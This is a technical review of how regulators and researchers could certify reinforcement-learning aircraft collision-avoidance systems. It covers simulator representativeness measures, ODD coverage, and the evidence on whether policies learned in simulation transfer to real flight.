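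The terms "fair", "good" and "high" are not defined by measurements. Ribeiro and colleagues present the framework as a first step and plan to apply it to systems in the final stage of development. Guidance on how to build and benchmark a simulator would come later. They also acknowledge that the problem is circular, because nobody can fully understand how a training environment differs from real operations until systems are in use, and systems can't enter use without certification.

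An applicant could partly avoid this circularity by carrying the controller on ordinary flights with its commands disconnected. Engineers could then compare the traffic it encounters to the simulated traffic, but they would not learn how other crews would respond to its manoeuvres.

### Evidence about the simulator

AMLAS-RL adapts an existing method for building safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) note that the original method does not suit reinforcement learning because its data stage ends with fixed data sets. They replace these with three plans: one for training the controller, one for the developers' own tests, and one, by an independent team, for verifying the result.

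The original method requires data to be accurate, complete, relevant and balanced, and Imrie and colleagues apply the same four properties to simulated training. The simulator is accurate if it reproduces real dynamics, complete if it covers the operating environment, and relevant if its inputs mirror those of the deployed system. In collision avoidance, relevance would mean altitude reports as coarse as those of real transponders. Balance depends on the training plan, which should encourage exploration and revisit particular states where appropriate.

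Balance in this sense differs from EASA's representativeness. A training plan could make slow closures a quarter of all encounters because the learner needs the practice, even though they are only 2% of real traffic in the opening section's example. Under DM-07-2, the same choice would look like a fault in the training set. AMLAS-RL therefore better suits people who want to train on dangerous cases.

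Imrie and colleagues also recommend judging sequences of actions, because it is hard to say whether a single action is safe without knowing what follows. The ACAS X failures that Lee and colleagues found support this, since a sensible climb advisory became dangerous once the two aircraft had crossed in altitude. A simulator could have the right proportion of climbing aircraft at each instant and still produce too few encounters of this kind.

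An applicant could probably follow AMLAS-RL, partly because the applicant decides how much evidence is enough and then defends that choice. Its worked example is a wheeled vehicle, a much easier case than an aircraft. The vehicle must have at least a 60% probability of reaching its goal, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and have at most a 10% probability of hitting an obstacle. A thousand simulated trips would be enough to measure a collision rate of 10% to within about two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The vehicle exists only in simulation, so the example can't show how an applicant would prove that a simulator reproduces the real world.

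### The American approach

The FAA is gaining experience from individual products before it writes general standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that for each new kind of system, the applicant and the FAA can agree on what evidence is needed in a document called an issue paper.

Their main example is a small neural network from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network's operational design domain (ODD), how the company collected and prepared the training data, and how the network performed in tests. The FAA accepted this kind of evidence as a way to show compliance.

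This is a weak precedent for collision avoidance. Collins chose a product at assurance level D, where errors do little harm, and the pilot makes every decision. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so its outputs can be checked against that algorithm's. An applicant using reinforcement learning would have to justify a simulator that models many other aircraft, each with its own crew, and would have no reference for the best action.

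The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and reserves the first approvals for learned systems. A policy trained in a simulator and then fixed would meet that condition. The FAA also wants to start with narrow, less critical uses and suggests gaining experience with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo operations.

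This approach does not commit the FAA to any of the three positions. One issue paper could rely mainly on an encounter model, while another could require searches for failures or months of flight trials. Applicants can negotiate requirements they can meet, but a standard agreed for one product may not suit the next.

### What would settle the dispute

A final version of Issue 03 could settle who sets the standard in Europe, but it would settle how close the match must be only if it went beyond terms such as "high fidelity". One way to set a more precise requirement is to work backwards from a safety target. Suppose the target allows NMACs in 2 of every 100,000 encounters, and a controller has an NMAC in one of every million common encounters and one of every 100 encounters of a rare kind. The controller meets the target if the rare kind makes up no more than 0.19% of encounters. If 10 of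 10,000 recorded encounters are of that kind, their true share is below about 0.17% with 95% confidence, which is precise enough to conclude that the controller meets the target.

The applicant would then have a definite limit to meet, and the authority would know the reason for it. But the calculation relies on the one-in-100 figure, which comes from the simulator, so the limit is wrong if real intruders behave differently in those rare encounters.

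An experiment could test whether such limits are useful. Researchers could train the same type of controller in several simulators, each with a known mismatch to recorded traffic, and test every version on other recordings and in flight trials. If a larger mismatch reliably led to worse performance, authorities could set a maximum. If controllers from closely matched simulators still failed in unexpected ways, the case for requiring flight evidence would be much stronger. The ACAS Xa study gives some reason to expect surprises. CREME's builders were satisfied with its distributions, yet the model and the recordings gave opposite results on whether ACAS Xa made level-offs through an unequipped intruder's altitude more or less common.

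## Can representativeness be measured?

A regulator can limit the mismatch between simulated and real traffic only if engineers can measure it. EASA suggests some statistical tests for checking data against the distribution in an ODD but gives no pass mark. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting such objectives.

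In August 2026, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, which proposes a procedure with numerical limits. They tried three measures of mismatch on simulated encounters and kept two.

### Three measures of mismatch

All three compare the data with the target distribution they should follow. Engineers divide a parameter's range into k bins, where bin i contains a share pᵢ of the target distribution and a share qᵢ of the data.

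The chi-squared test estimates how likely a difference at least this large would be if the n samples really came from the target:

$$\chi^2=n\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

If the result exceeds a critical value that depends on k, the data fail the test. With three bins and the usual 5% significance level, that value is 5.99.

Suppose intruders are binned as well below the ownship, near its level or well above it. The target shares are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, but the shares in the data are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Every bin contains data, so the data pass a check for empty bins. But with 100 samples, χ² is 64, so they clearly fail a χ² test against the target shares.

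The test's weakness is that, for given shares, χ² is proportional to the sample size n. If the data had shares of 0.251, 0.498 and 0.251, hardly any engineer would object. Yet χ² would rise from 0.016 with 1,000 samples, which passes easily, to about 32 with 1.97 million, which clearly fails.

Small samples cause different problems. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a study of a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. According to Stefani and colleagues, the study compared the durations of flight phases with normal distributions, mainly using the chi-squared test. The test was unreliable when bins had few expected samples. Some data failed it even though they appeared to fit well, and changing the significance level could change the result.

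Cramér's V removes the factor n, so it measures the size of a mismatch instead of the evidence that one exists:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}}$$

In the three-bin example, V is √(0.16 + 0.32 + 0.16) = 0.8, whatever the number of samples.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses the ratio of the two shares:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\parallel Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

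For the same data it is 0.25 ln 5 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.25 ln 5, or about 0.51. It rises steeply when the data lack something that the target includes. An empty bin would make it infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give each empty bin a share of one in a million.

Both measures are zero for a perfect match. The DLR ratings are:

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
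| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The three-bin example fails on both. The limits do not refer to aircraft or collisions. Stefani and colleagues adapted them from general statistical conventions and present them as engineering guidance.

### What the DLR study found

The team reused simulations of HCAS and VCAS, the research networks for horizontal and vertical advisories. Each simulated encounter began about 55 seconds before closest approach, and the ownship automatically followed its advisory from about 30 seconds before. For each system, the recordings contained 1.97 million rows, each giving the state of an encounter at one moment. The simulations had not been designed to be representative, and the team used them only to demonstrate the method.

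The ODDs were narrow. In the HCAS encounters, the ownship always flew at 865 ft per second, and the intruder's permitted speeds spanned only 23 ft per second. In the VCAS encounters, the intruder always flew level. The team also left out the previous advisory.

The procedure ranks the possible sources for each target. Engineers should use real-world data if they have them. Otherwise, they should use the first available of these: data from a representative reference simulation, a physically reasonable assumption such as a uniform or normal distribution, and expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, they mark the target as undefined. They must also document where each target came from. For this demonstration, Stefani and colleagues relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions.

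| Parameter | Target | Range spanned | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS relative altitude | Normal | 93% | 90% | 1.04, fail | 0.17, good |
| VCAS ownship vertical rate | Normal | 88% | 64% | 1.55, fail | 0.24, moderate |
| VCAS time to closest approach | Uniform | 375% | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.0013, excellent |
| HCAS range to intruder | Uniform | 174% | 100% | 0.024, excellent | 0.021, excellent |
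| HCAS bearing | Uniform | 100% | 99% | 1.12, fail | 0.28, moderate |
| HCAS relative heading | Uniform | 100% | 95% | 1.16, fail | 0.56, fail |
| HCAS intruder speed | Uniform | 469% | 100% | 0.044, excellent | 0.020, excellent |
| HCAS time to closest approach | Uniform | 273% | 100% | 0.002, excellent | 0.006, excellent |

A range above 100% means that some data lay outside the ODD. For example, the simulator kept recording after closest approach, when the remaining time is negative. The two measures use only data inside the ODD.

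However many bins Stefani and colleagues used, the chi-squared test rejected even the VCAS time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. They therefore dropped the test as a pass criterion.

Relative altitude best shows why filling bins is not enough. The data covered 93% of the permitted range, but most points were within 500 ft of the ownship's altitude, while the target distribution was much wider.

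To pass, a parameter must have data in every bin and rate at least "good" on both measures. Based on the published figures, four of the eight parameters pass: range, intruder speed and both times to closest approach.

### An error in the published scores?

The published values of V are probably too small. When a mismatch is small and spread over many bins, the KL divergence is close to V²/2. The HCAS range has a KL divergence of 0.0236, so its V should be about 0.22, but the published value is 0.0212. The chi-squared result also suggests that the values are too small. With 1.97 million rows, a V of 0.0013 for the VCAS time to closest approach would give a χ² of about 3. Rejection with 100 bins requires about 123, so the test should have accepted this parameter.

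One likely explanation is that the software divided χ² by k − 1 as well as by n. With 100 bins, that would make V too small by a factor of √99, about 10. Undoing the division raises relative altitude from 0.17 to about 1.7, and vertical rate and bearing to more than 2, so all three fail on both measures. Range rises to 0.21, which is only "moderate". Intruder speed, with 20 bins, doesn't fit this correction exactly, but its KL divergence implies a V of about 0.3. Only the two times to closest approach would still pass.

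The correction would also remove most of the disagreement between the measures. Stefani and colleagues attribute that disagreement to empty bins, which inflate the KL divergence, but empty bins can't explain bearing's score of 1.12. Under a uniform target with 100 bins, each empty bin adds only 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001), or about 0.09, and bearing had at most one.

### What a good score means

A good score shows only that the data match the target. The target for vertical rate is a normal distribution, on the grounds that extreme rates are rare. But in the American encounters that Espindle and colleagues simulated, 60% to 75% of aircraft flew level. If the normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1,000 ft per minute, it puts only about 2.5% of aircraft in the bin that contains level flight. Real traffic with 60% of aircraft in that bin would then have a V of at least 3.6 and fail badly.

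Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the broad targets for altitude and vertical rate partly caused the failures, because realistic encounters concentrate at small altitude differences. They recommend replacing the targets with distributions from operational surveillance data. Until the targets are replaced, passing or failing them does not show how closely the simulation resembles real traffic.

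The time to closest approach matches its uniform target whether or not the simulated encounters are realistic. If a simulator records an encounter once a second, each encounter contributes one row with 40 seconds left, one with 39 and so on, so the distribution is uniform however the intruder behaves. The study gives this as the reason for choosing a uniform target. Range is similar, since two aircraft on straight paths at constant speed close by nearly the same distance every second until they are near each other.

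The vertical-rate data also include the ownship's avoidance manoeuvres, so a controller that climbed more gently would change the score even if the intruders behaved identically. This would make the score hard to interpret for a reinforcement learner, whose behaviour changes throughout training.

Another limitation is that the study tests each parameter separately. Suppose that half of all intruders are above the ownship and half below, that half climb and half descend, and that the two parameters are independent. In a faulty simulator, intruders above might always climb and those below always descend. Both parameters would still match their targets, but if the ownship flew level, every intruder would be moving away from it vertically. A test of the four combinations would reveal the fault, with a V of 1.

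Stefani and colleagues state that they do not examine the joint distribution and leave combinations to a separate completeness check. That check would detect that two of the four combinations were missing, but a simulator that produced each of those two once in a million encounters would pass.

Finally, rows from the same encounter are not independent. Relative heading may hardly change until an aircraft turns, so hundreds of rows can amount to almost a single observation. The VCAS recordings spanned about 150 seconds of time to closest approach. If every encounter contributed one row per second, the 1.97 million rows would come from only about 13,000 encounters.

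This undermines the chi-squared test, which assumes independent samples. It also affects V, because even a perfect simulator produces some mismatch by chance. For N independent encounters, that chance mismatch is roughly

$$V\approx\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{N}}$$

Data drawn from exactly the right distribution would score about 0.09 with 100 bins and 13,000 encounters, just inside the limit for "excellent". With only 1,000 encounters, the same kind of data would score 0.31, which rates as "poor". The DLR team recommends calculating how many samples each bin needs. It assumes that separate data sets are independent of each other, but doesn't discuss dependence between rows.

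The order of the bins also has no effect on either measure. Moving data between two bins with the same target share has the same effect on the score whether the bins are 56 ft or 2,000 ft apart. Stefani and colleagues suggest looking for measures better suited to ordered quantities.

### Why nobody can test every combination

Testing combinations quickly becomes expensive. The same group's paper on completeness, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divides the inputs of a vertical collision avoidance network into 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical rate, 60 for time to closest approach and 9 for the previous advisory. Together they make

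$$100\times32\times32\times60\times9=55{,}296{,}000$$

combinations, or cells. An encounter passes through only one cell for each second of remaining time, so visiting them all would take at least 921,600 encounters. A second intruder with its own altitude, vertical rate and time to closest approach would raise the number of cells to about 10.6 trillion.

To make the task manageable, Stefani and colleagues remove cells. They treat the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical rate as single bins, which leaves 192,000. They then remove states from which the ownship could not reach the intruder's altitude in time. With t seconds left, a maximum vertical rate of 3,200 ft per minute and a level intruder, they keep only altitude differences up to

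$$h_{\max}(t)=\min\left(1500,\;100+\frac{3200}{60}\,t\right)\ \text{ft}$$

With 10 seconds left, for example, an intruder 700 ft above doesn't count, because the limit is 633 ft. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. That leaves 76,416 cells.

The 1.97 million rows from the earlier simulations filled only 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. The other 74,415 form a list of gaps that engineers can use to generate new encounters. This list is the method's most useful product because it identifies specific untested situations, which a single score can't do.

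Stefani and colleagues' claim that no safety-relevant combination is lost is too strong when the controller being tested might itself create danger. With TCAS 7.1 on both aircraft, about a fifth of the remaining risk came from NMACs that happened only because TCAS had intervened. Two aircraft that are moving apart can still collide if an advisory turns one of them back. Removing the intruder's vertical rate also excludes encounters like the one at Überlingen, where both aircraft descended.

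Filling a cell also proves little by itself, because one row is enough to fill it, even if the controller then gives the wrong advice. The paper describes coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

*Pairwise coverage* is a less demanding alternative that requires every pair of values from different parameters to occur together at least once, whatever values the other parameters take. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA already anticipates it. With the bins of the August study, the five HCAS parameters have two billion possible combinations. The 1.97 million rows would cover less than 0.1% of these even if every row had a different combination. Pairwise coverage involves only 68,000 pairs, and each row covers ten of them.

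Covering only pairs of conditions takes fewer tests but can miss dangers that need three or more conditions at once. In the ACAS X failures that Lee and colleagues found, one aircraft was above the other, the two were about to cross in altitude, and the pilot had not yet responded. A test set could include every pair of those conditions without including all three together.

Density-based methods measure coverage without bins. Stefani and colleagues report that Hirschle and colleagues compared three of them. One draws the smallest convex shape around all the data and measures its volume. It can't detect holes, so a set with very fast and very slow closures but none in between would appear complete. Another draws a sphere around each sample and adds up the volumes. Overlapping spheres can push the coverage above 100%, and the result depends heavily on the chosen radius.

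Hirschle and colleagues preferred kernel density estimation, which puts a small smooth bump on each sample and averages them:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_h(x-x_i)$$

Here K is the shape of the bump and h is its width. Regions of low estimated density are gaps in the data. This method handles additional parameters better than the other two, but it still needs a great deal of data. If samples are spread evenly over five parameters, a box-shaped neighbourhood that holds 1% of them must span about 40% of each parameter's range. Averaging over such a large region can easily hide a small, dangerous gap.

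### Complete data can be unrepresentative

Between 2022 and 2024, the EU-funded MLEAP project looked for practical ways to assess both properties. Its members were the French national testing laboratory LNE, the consultancy Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis. According to slides from an EASA conference, they found more than 80 methods and selected about 20 for further testing. They concluded that each combination of task and data set needs its own assessment.

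The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) uses the ACAS Xu tables as a test case and describes an attempt to inspect them with principal component analysis, which projects data onto the directions in which they vary most. The consortium expected an even cloud of points but saw vertical lines separated by gaps. This pattern probably arose because each variable takes only a few fixed values, but the consortium called the result inconclusive and said that it raised questions about whether the data were complete and representative.

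The six variables that describe the encounter take 10, 12, 12, 39, 41 and 41 values, which makes about 94 million combinations. Multiplying by the five previous advisories gives the 472 million states that Perotto calculated. The table contains every combination once, so it is complete on its own grid but can't show how often aircraft enter each state.

The MLEAP Consortium had a similar difficulty outside aviation. It tried to judge whether a collection of weed photographs represented the weeds in European fields, but could find no count of those weeds. Comparing two data sets was easier, but the consortium wrote that a general method for comparing a data set with the real phenomenon "remains an open challenge". EASA said the findings would support its rulemaking on AI.

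The consortium also describes a trade-off, because developers have to exaggerate rare cases for a model to learn them. The opening section's two sets of 100 encounters show how this affects the DLR measures. Set A has realistic proportions but no slow closures by climbing or descending intruders. Its KL divergence of 0.047 and V of 0.09 are both "excellent", but the check for empty bins would reject it. Set B has 25 encounters of each kind and no empty bins, but it fails both measures, with a KL divergence of 0.68 and a V of 3.8.

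The DLR procedure checks representativeness first and completeness second, and returns to the start whenever engineers add data. This could take many rounds, because adding rare encounters to fill empty cells makes those encounters too common, and engineers must then add many more ordinary ones to restore the proportions. If the rarest required cell accounts for one encounter in ten million, a set that is both complete and representative needs about ten million encounters. Keeping a complete set and weighting its encounters, as in importance sampling, would be simpler.

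### What would settle the dispute

The first step would be to agree on targets, so that a company could no longer choose one that its simulator already meets. An authority could publish distributions from surveillance data, perhaps using the recorded encounters behind models such as CREME, and keep some recordings back for testing. It would also have to define a sample. Taking one row from each encounter, at a fixed time before any advisory, would make the samples far less dependent on each other, exclude the controller's own manoeuvres, and prevent simulators from easily matching the target for time to closest approach.

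Joint tests would then have to cover the combinations of parameters that matter most for collisions, such as relative altitude with both aircraft's vertical rates. Dividing each of those three parameters into ten bins gives 1,000 cells, which is manageable. Tests that look at a single moment would still miss patterns that develop over time, such as CREME's shortage of level-offs, so a test should also compare how often whole manoeuvres occur in simulated and real traffic.

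Finally, the pass marks would have to depend on collision risk. In an earlier example, a model put the share of dangerous encounters at 0.1% instead of the true 0.5%, which made its risk estimate too low by a factor of 4.6. Compared with the true shares, the model's traffic has a KL divergence of 0.004 and a V of 0.06, and neither kind of encounter is missing. The DLR procedure would still rate this traffic "excellent" on both measures.

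A better limit follows from the definition of V. If R is the overall probability of an NMAC, and σ is the standard deviation of that probability across the different kinds of encounter in the target, then

$$|R_{\text{data}}-R_{\text{target}}|\le V\sigma$$

In the example, the true risk is 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ and σ is about 0.0007. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, V would have to be below about 0.007, less than a tenth of the DLR limit for "excellent". The formula assumes the simulator gives the right NMAC probability for each kind of encounter, which can't be checked by comparing traffic.

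Such a strict limit would also require far more data. If encounters are sorted into two bins, reducing the mismatch due to chance to 0.007 takes about 19,000 independent encounters. With 100 bins, it takes about 1.9 million, more than the 1.6 million pairs of aircraft in CREME's radar data.

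## Does a policy learned in simulation keep working outside it?

A simulator could pass every test in the previous section and still give a reinforcement learner unrealistic experience, because the learner's manoeuvres affect which situations it meets after each encounter begins.

### Avoidance changes the traffic

Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far avoidance can reshape traffic. They simulated drones flying between random points in a 10 by 10 km area and counted how many intruders each encounter involved, with and without an avoidance system. They compared the two distributions, P and Q, using the total variation distance:

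$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event.

One system was a lookup table computed by dynamic programming for pairs of aircraft. In another, a neural network learned by trial and error what correction to add to the table's values. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) meant that two aircraft were 150 m or less apart.

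| Take-offs per km² per hour | System | NMACs per 1,000 flight hours | Path length, direct route = 1 | Total variation distance from traffic with no system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 12.1 | 1.00 | |
| 5 | Table | 4.8 | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| 5 | Table with learned correction | 3.0 | 1.11 | 0.02 |
| 60 | None | 85.5 | 1.00 | |
| 60 | Table | 92.3 | 7.69 | 0.41 |
| 60 | Table with learned correction | 17.4 | 1.62 | 0.28 |

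In sparse traffic, neither system changed the encounters much. In dense traffic, the table made drones turn so often that they flew nearly eight times the direct distance and kept meeting more drones. The hourly rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) was at least as high as with no system. If the drones kept their speed, each trip had about eight times as many NMACs as a trip without the system. Traffic recorded before anyone installed the system would not have shown this.

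The learned correction did much better, but the study gives little evidence about real airspace. Training used one million encounters generated by Lincoln Laboratory's uncorrelated model, but only for the angles at which intruders came into range. The intruders then flew a randomised version of the table's own policy. Li and colleagues tested the result only in simulation, without recorded traffic or flights.

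### Rewards for a simulator's mistakes

Training favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including manoeuvres that score well only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose the real risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is 1% when passing behind an intruder and 3% when passing in front. If the simulated intruders never turn or speed up, the simulated risk of passing in front might be only 0.5%. The learner will then choose the more dangerous manoeuvre, and further tests in the same simulator won't reveal the error.

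*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023), from a Boeing project, describes a policy that steers a light aircraft around one intruder and back to its route. The simulated intruder never changed its intended course or reacted to the other aircraft, and the policy received the intruder's exact position and speed. Training of this kind doesn't reward a policy for leaving room in case the intruder turns. If an intruder flying at 60 m/s turns by 30 degrees over ten seconds and then flies straight for another 20, it ends up about 750 m to the side of its original path, so a gap of that size could disappear in half a minute.

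The policy avoided the intruder and returned to its route in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. In most of the failures, the aircraft started too close together. But these intruders were passive too, so the 98% doesn't measure how well the policy avoids intruders that turn. Osipychev and colleagues acknowledge that assuming passive intruders is a strong assumption and plan to relax it.

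Formal analysis can find some faults that such tests miss. Cofer (2023), of Collins Aerospace, describes checking a Boeing collision avoidance network with Marabou, a program that can prove or disprove that a statement about a network holds for every input in a given range. The network always turned the ownship away when the two aircraft were flying in the same direction dangerously close together, but it did not always do so when an intruder was approaching and already at the minimum distance. Such proofs don't depend on which encounters a simulator produces, although engineers still have to think of the right statement to check.

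### How much a small mismatch can matter

A simple calculation bounds the damage from a mismatch between simulation and reality. If the simulated and real distributions of the next state under a fixed policy differ by at most e in total variation in every state, then a simulated flight can be paired with a real one so that, whenever both are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e.

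If the two flights start identically, they are still identical after T steps with a probability of at least (1 − e)ᵀ. Only flights that have separated can end differently, so

$$|P_{\text{real}}(\text{NMAC})-P_{\text{sim}}(\text{NMAC})|\le 1-(1-e)^T\le Te$$

With T = 40 one-second steps and e = 0.001, the limit is 0.04, or 4%. In the tests of TCAS on the American correlated model, the NMAC probability was 0.022%, so the error could be up to about 180 times the risk. Reducing the limit to a tenth of that risk would require e to be below about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. To show with 95% confidence that a single unmodelled manoeuvre is that rare in a given state, engineers would need about 5.5 million independent observations of that state in which the manoeuvre never occurred.

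This is a worst case. It would occur if, for example, real intruders had one chance in 1,000 each second of making an inescapable turn that the simulator left out. Most differences are less harmful. If V(s′) is the simulated probability of an NMAC from state s′ onwards, the exact difference is

$$P_{\text{real}}-P_{\text{sim}}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(P_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s_t)-P_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s_t)\big)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

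A mismatch therefore matters only if it occurs in states the aircraft visits and changes the chance of an NMAC. If V never differs by more than Δ between the possible next states, the limit falls to TeΔ. With Δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.0004, still nearly twice the TCAS figure. If the mismatch also occurs only during the last five seconds, the limit is 0.00005, about a quarter of the TCAS figure.

Both refinements depend on the policy. Δ is small for a policy that leaves wide gaps, because a small unexpected change hardly affects its risk. A simulator that is accurate enough for that policy may not be for one that has learned to pass close to intruders, because Δ is then large.

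### Reinforcement learning against the ACAS Xu tables

Perotto's proposal to use deep reinforcement learning for ACAS Xu contains no experiments, but Lincoln Laboratory had already tried the idea. Cone, Owen and colleagues trained a network that chooses turns and climbs together in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022). They sampled headings, speeds and vertical rates uniformly and positioned the aircraft so that about 40% of encounters would end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) without avoidance. The intruder usually continued its last manoeuvre and occasionally switched to another.

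They then tested the network on 50,000 encounters from Lincoln Laboratory's correlated model, so the test traffic differed from the training traffic. It was still simulated, and they did not use recorded encounters or test flights.

| System | NMACs | Alerts | Reversed advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.098% | 19.5% | 0.29% |
| Reinforcement learning, original rewards | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
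| Reinforcement learning, tuned rewards | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |

Even after tuning, the learned policy had about 2.4 times as many NMACs as ACAS Xu and alerted more often. The comparison may also overstate the policy's performance, because Cone and colleagues tried 147 sets of reward values, trained three networks for each, and tested the policy they chose on the same encounters they had used to choose it.

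The percentages are hard to interpret. Half the test encounters would have ended in an NMAC without avoidance, so a system that alerted in only a fifth of encounters could not have prevented nearly all of them. The published rates are probably weighted to match the full set of ten million encounters, of which only about 1% seem to end in an NMAC without avoidance.

Many of the networks learned to alert in almost every encounter. Cone and colleagues suspect that the high share of NMACs in training made them too cautious, which is plausible but untested. They suggest varying the share in future work. Results also varied by chance. Three networks trained with the same reward values, differing only in their random starting values and training samples, alerted in 19%, 92% and 32% of encounters. One network's results are therefore a poor guide to another's, even when both were trained in the same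 simulator.

The mismatch in traffic may not explain the whole gap with ACAS Xu. *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (Alvarez, Brittain and Young, 2024) reports that in FAA research, neural-network versions of ACAS X failed to match the published standards' balance between safety and alerting, despite using the same training environment and encounter models. This suggests that the networks also learned imperfectly.

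More recent studies focus on keeping drones apart before they need last-minute manoeuvres. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), learned policies produced 71.4% fewer simulated near mid-air collisions than hand-written rules when two fleets had different characteristics, and 43.3% fewer when they had the same ones. But when the fleets differed, 2.19% more missions succeeded with one fleet using the rules than with both using learned policies. A policy's results depend partly on how the other aircraft choose their manoeuvres, which a developer may not control.

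### From simulators to real aircraft

The Boeing policy was used outside the simulator. Osipychev and colleagues had trained it for about a million encounters, or three years of simulated time, in a simple two-dimensional simulation. To make its manoeuvres feasible for a real Cessna 208, they made the simulated aircraft less agile than the real one. For example, it could turn at no more than 3 degrees per second, while the Cessna could turn at 5.

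Sending the policy's commands directly to the aircraft's controller still caused oscillations, because the real dynamics differed from the simulated ones. The team instead used the policy to plan a route of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, and left the existing controller to follow it. This worked in a high-fidelity simulation, whether the intruder crossed from the left or right, approached head-on or flew the same course. The team then demonstrated the system on a Cessna in Washington State in 2021, but left the flight data for a separate paper.

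*Reinforcement Learning for Collision-free Flight Exploiting Deep Collision Encoding* (Kulkarni and Alexis, 2024) describes a small drone that avoids stationary obstacles. Its policy learned entirely in simulation, but its camera data came through a separate network trained on 10,000 real and 21,000 simulated depth images. In simulated rooms, the drone reached its goal in 99.4% of runs with no obstacles and 70.8% of runs with 30. It also flew through a forest in a second simulator, although the policy had never trained on trees.

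The real drone weighed 1.2 kg and flew at up to 1.2 m/s. In all three flights that Kulkarni and Alexis describe, it reached its goal through obstacles that were not in its training. These flights show that transfer is possible, but three successes in three flights are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

Avoiding other aircraft differs from avoiding fixed obstacles because the other crew may turn in response to the aeroplane's manoeuvre. A box stays where it is whatever the drone does, so engineers can build a realistic obstacle course without modelling anyone's decisions. The drone can also slow down or stop, while an aeroplane has to keep moving, and a drone crash at walking pace does so little damage that engineers can risk one. Successful flights around obstacles therefore test the sensors and the drone's dynamics, but not how another crew responds, which is the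 hardest behaviour to reproduce in encounter models.

According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified fighter jet, in military tests that included practice dogfights in which the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose engagements. This is good evidence that learned controllers can cope with real aerodynamics at high speed, but the opposing pilot was taking part in a planned exercise, unlike the crew in an accidental encounter.

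### Varying the simulator during training

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for errors in the simulator by changing the simulator's settings from one training run to the next. If ξ stands for the settings and J(π, ξ) for the total reward that policy π earns under them, training looks for

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

Ideally, the real world then resembles another sample from p. Kulkarni and Alexis applied random pushes and twists to the drone, varied the delay between camera images, and shifted the camera by up to 5 cm and rotated it by up to 3 degrees. They also added sensor noise and changed the response time of the drone's speed controller by up to 10%. But they did not fly a policy trained without these variations, and they credit the successful transfer mainly to their image network.

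Randomisation protects a policy only against errors in the conditions that the designer thought to vary. Randomising the wind and the sensors, for example, would not help the Boeing policy handle an intruder that turns. Varying conditions over too wide a range can also cause needless alerts, as training against hostile intruders can.

Some researchers vary the training traffic. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) uses the BlueSky traffic simulator to train aircraft on two routes that cross at a random angle between 0 and 180 degrees. *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (2026) instead describes each aircraft's surroundings in a way that stays the same when the whole scene rotates, so the policy doesn't have to be trained on every orientation. Both approaches help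 with unfamiliar geometry but don't make the other aircraft's decisions more realistic.

### Training against an adversary

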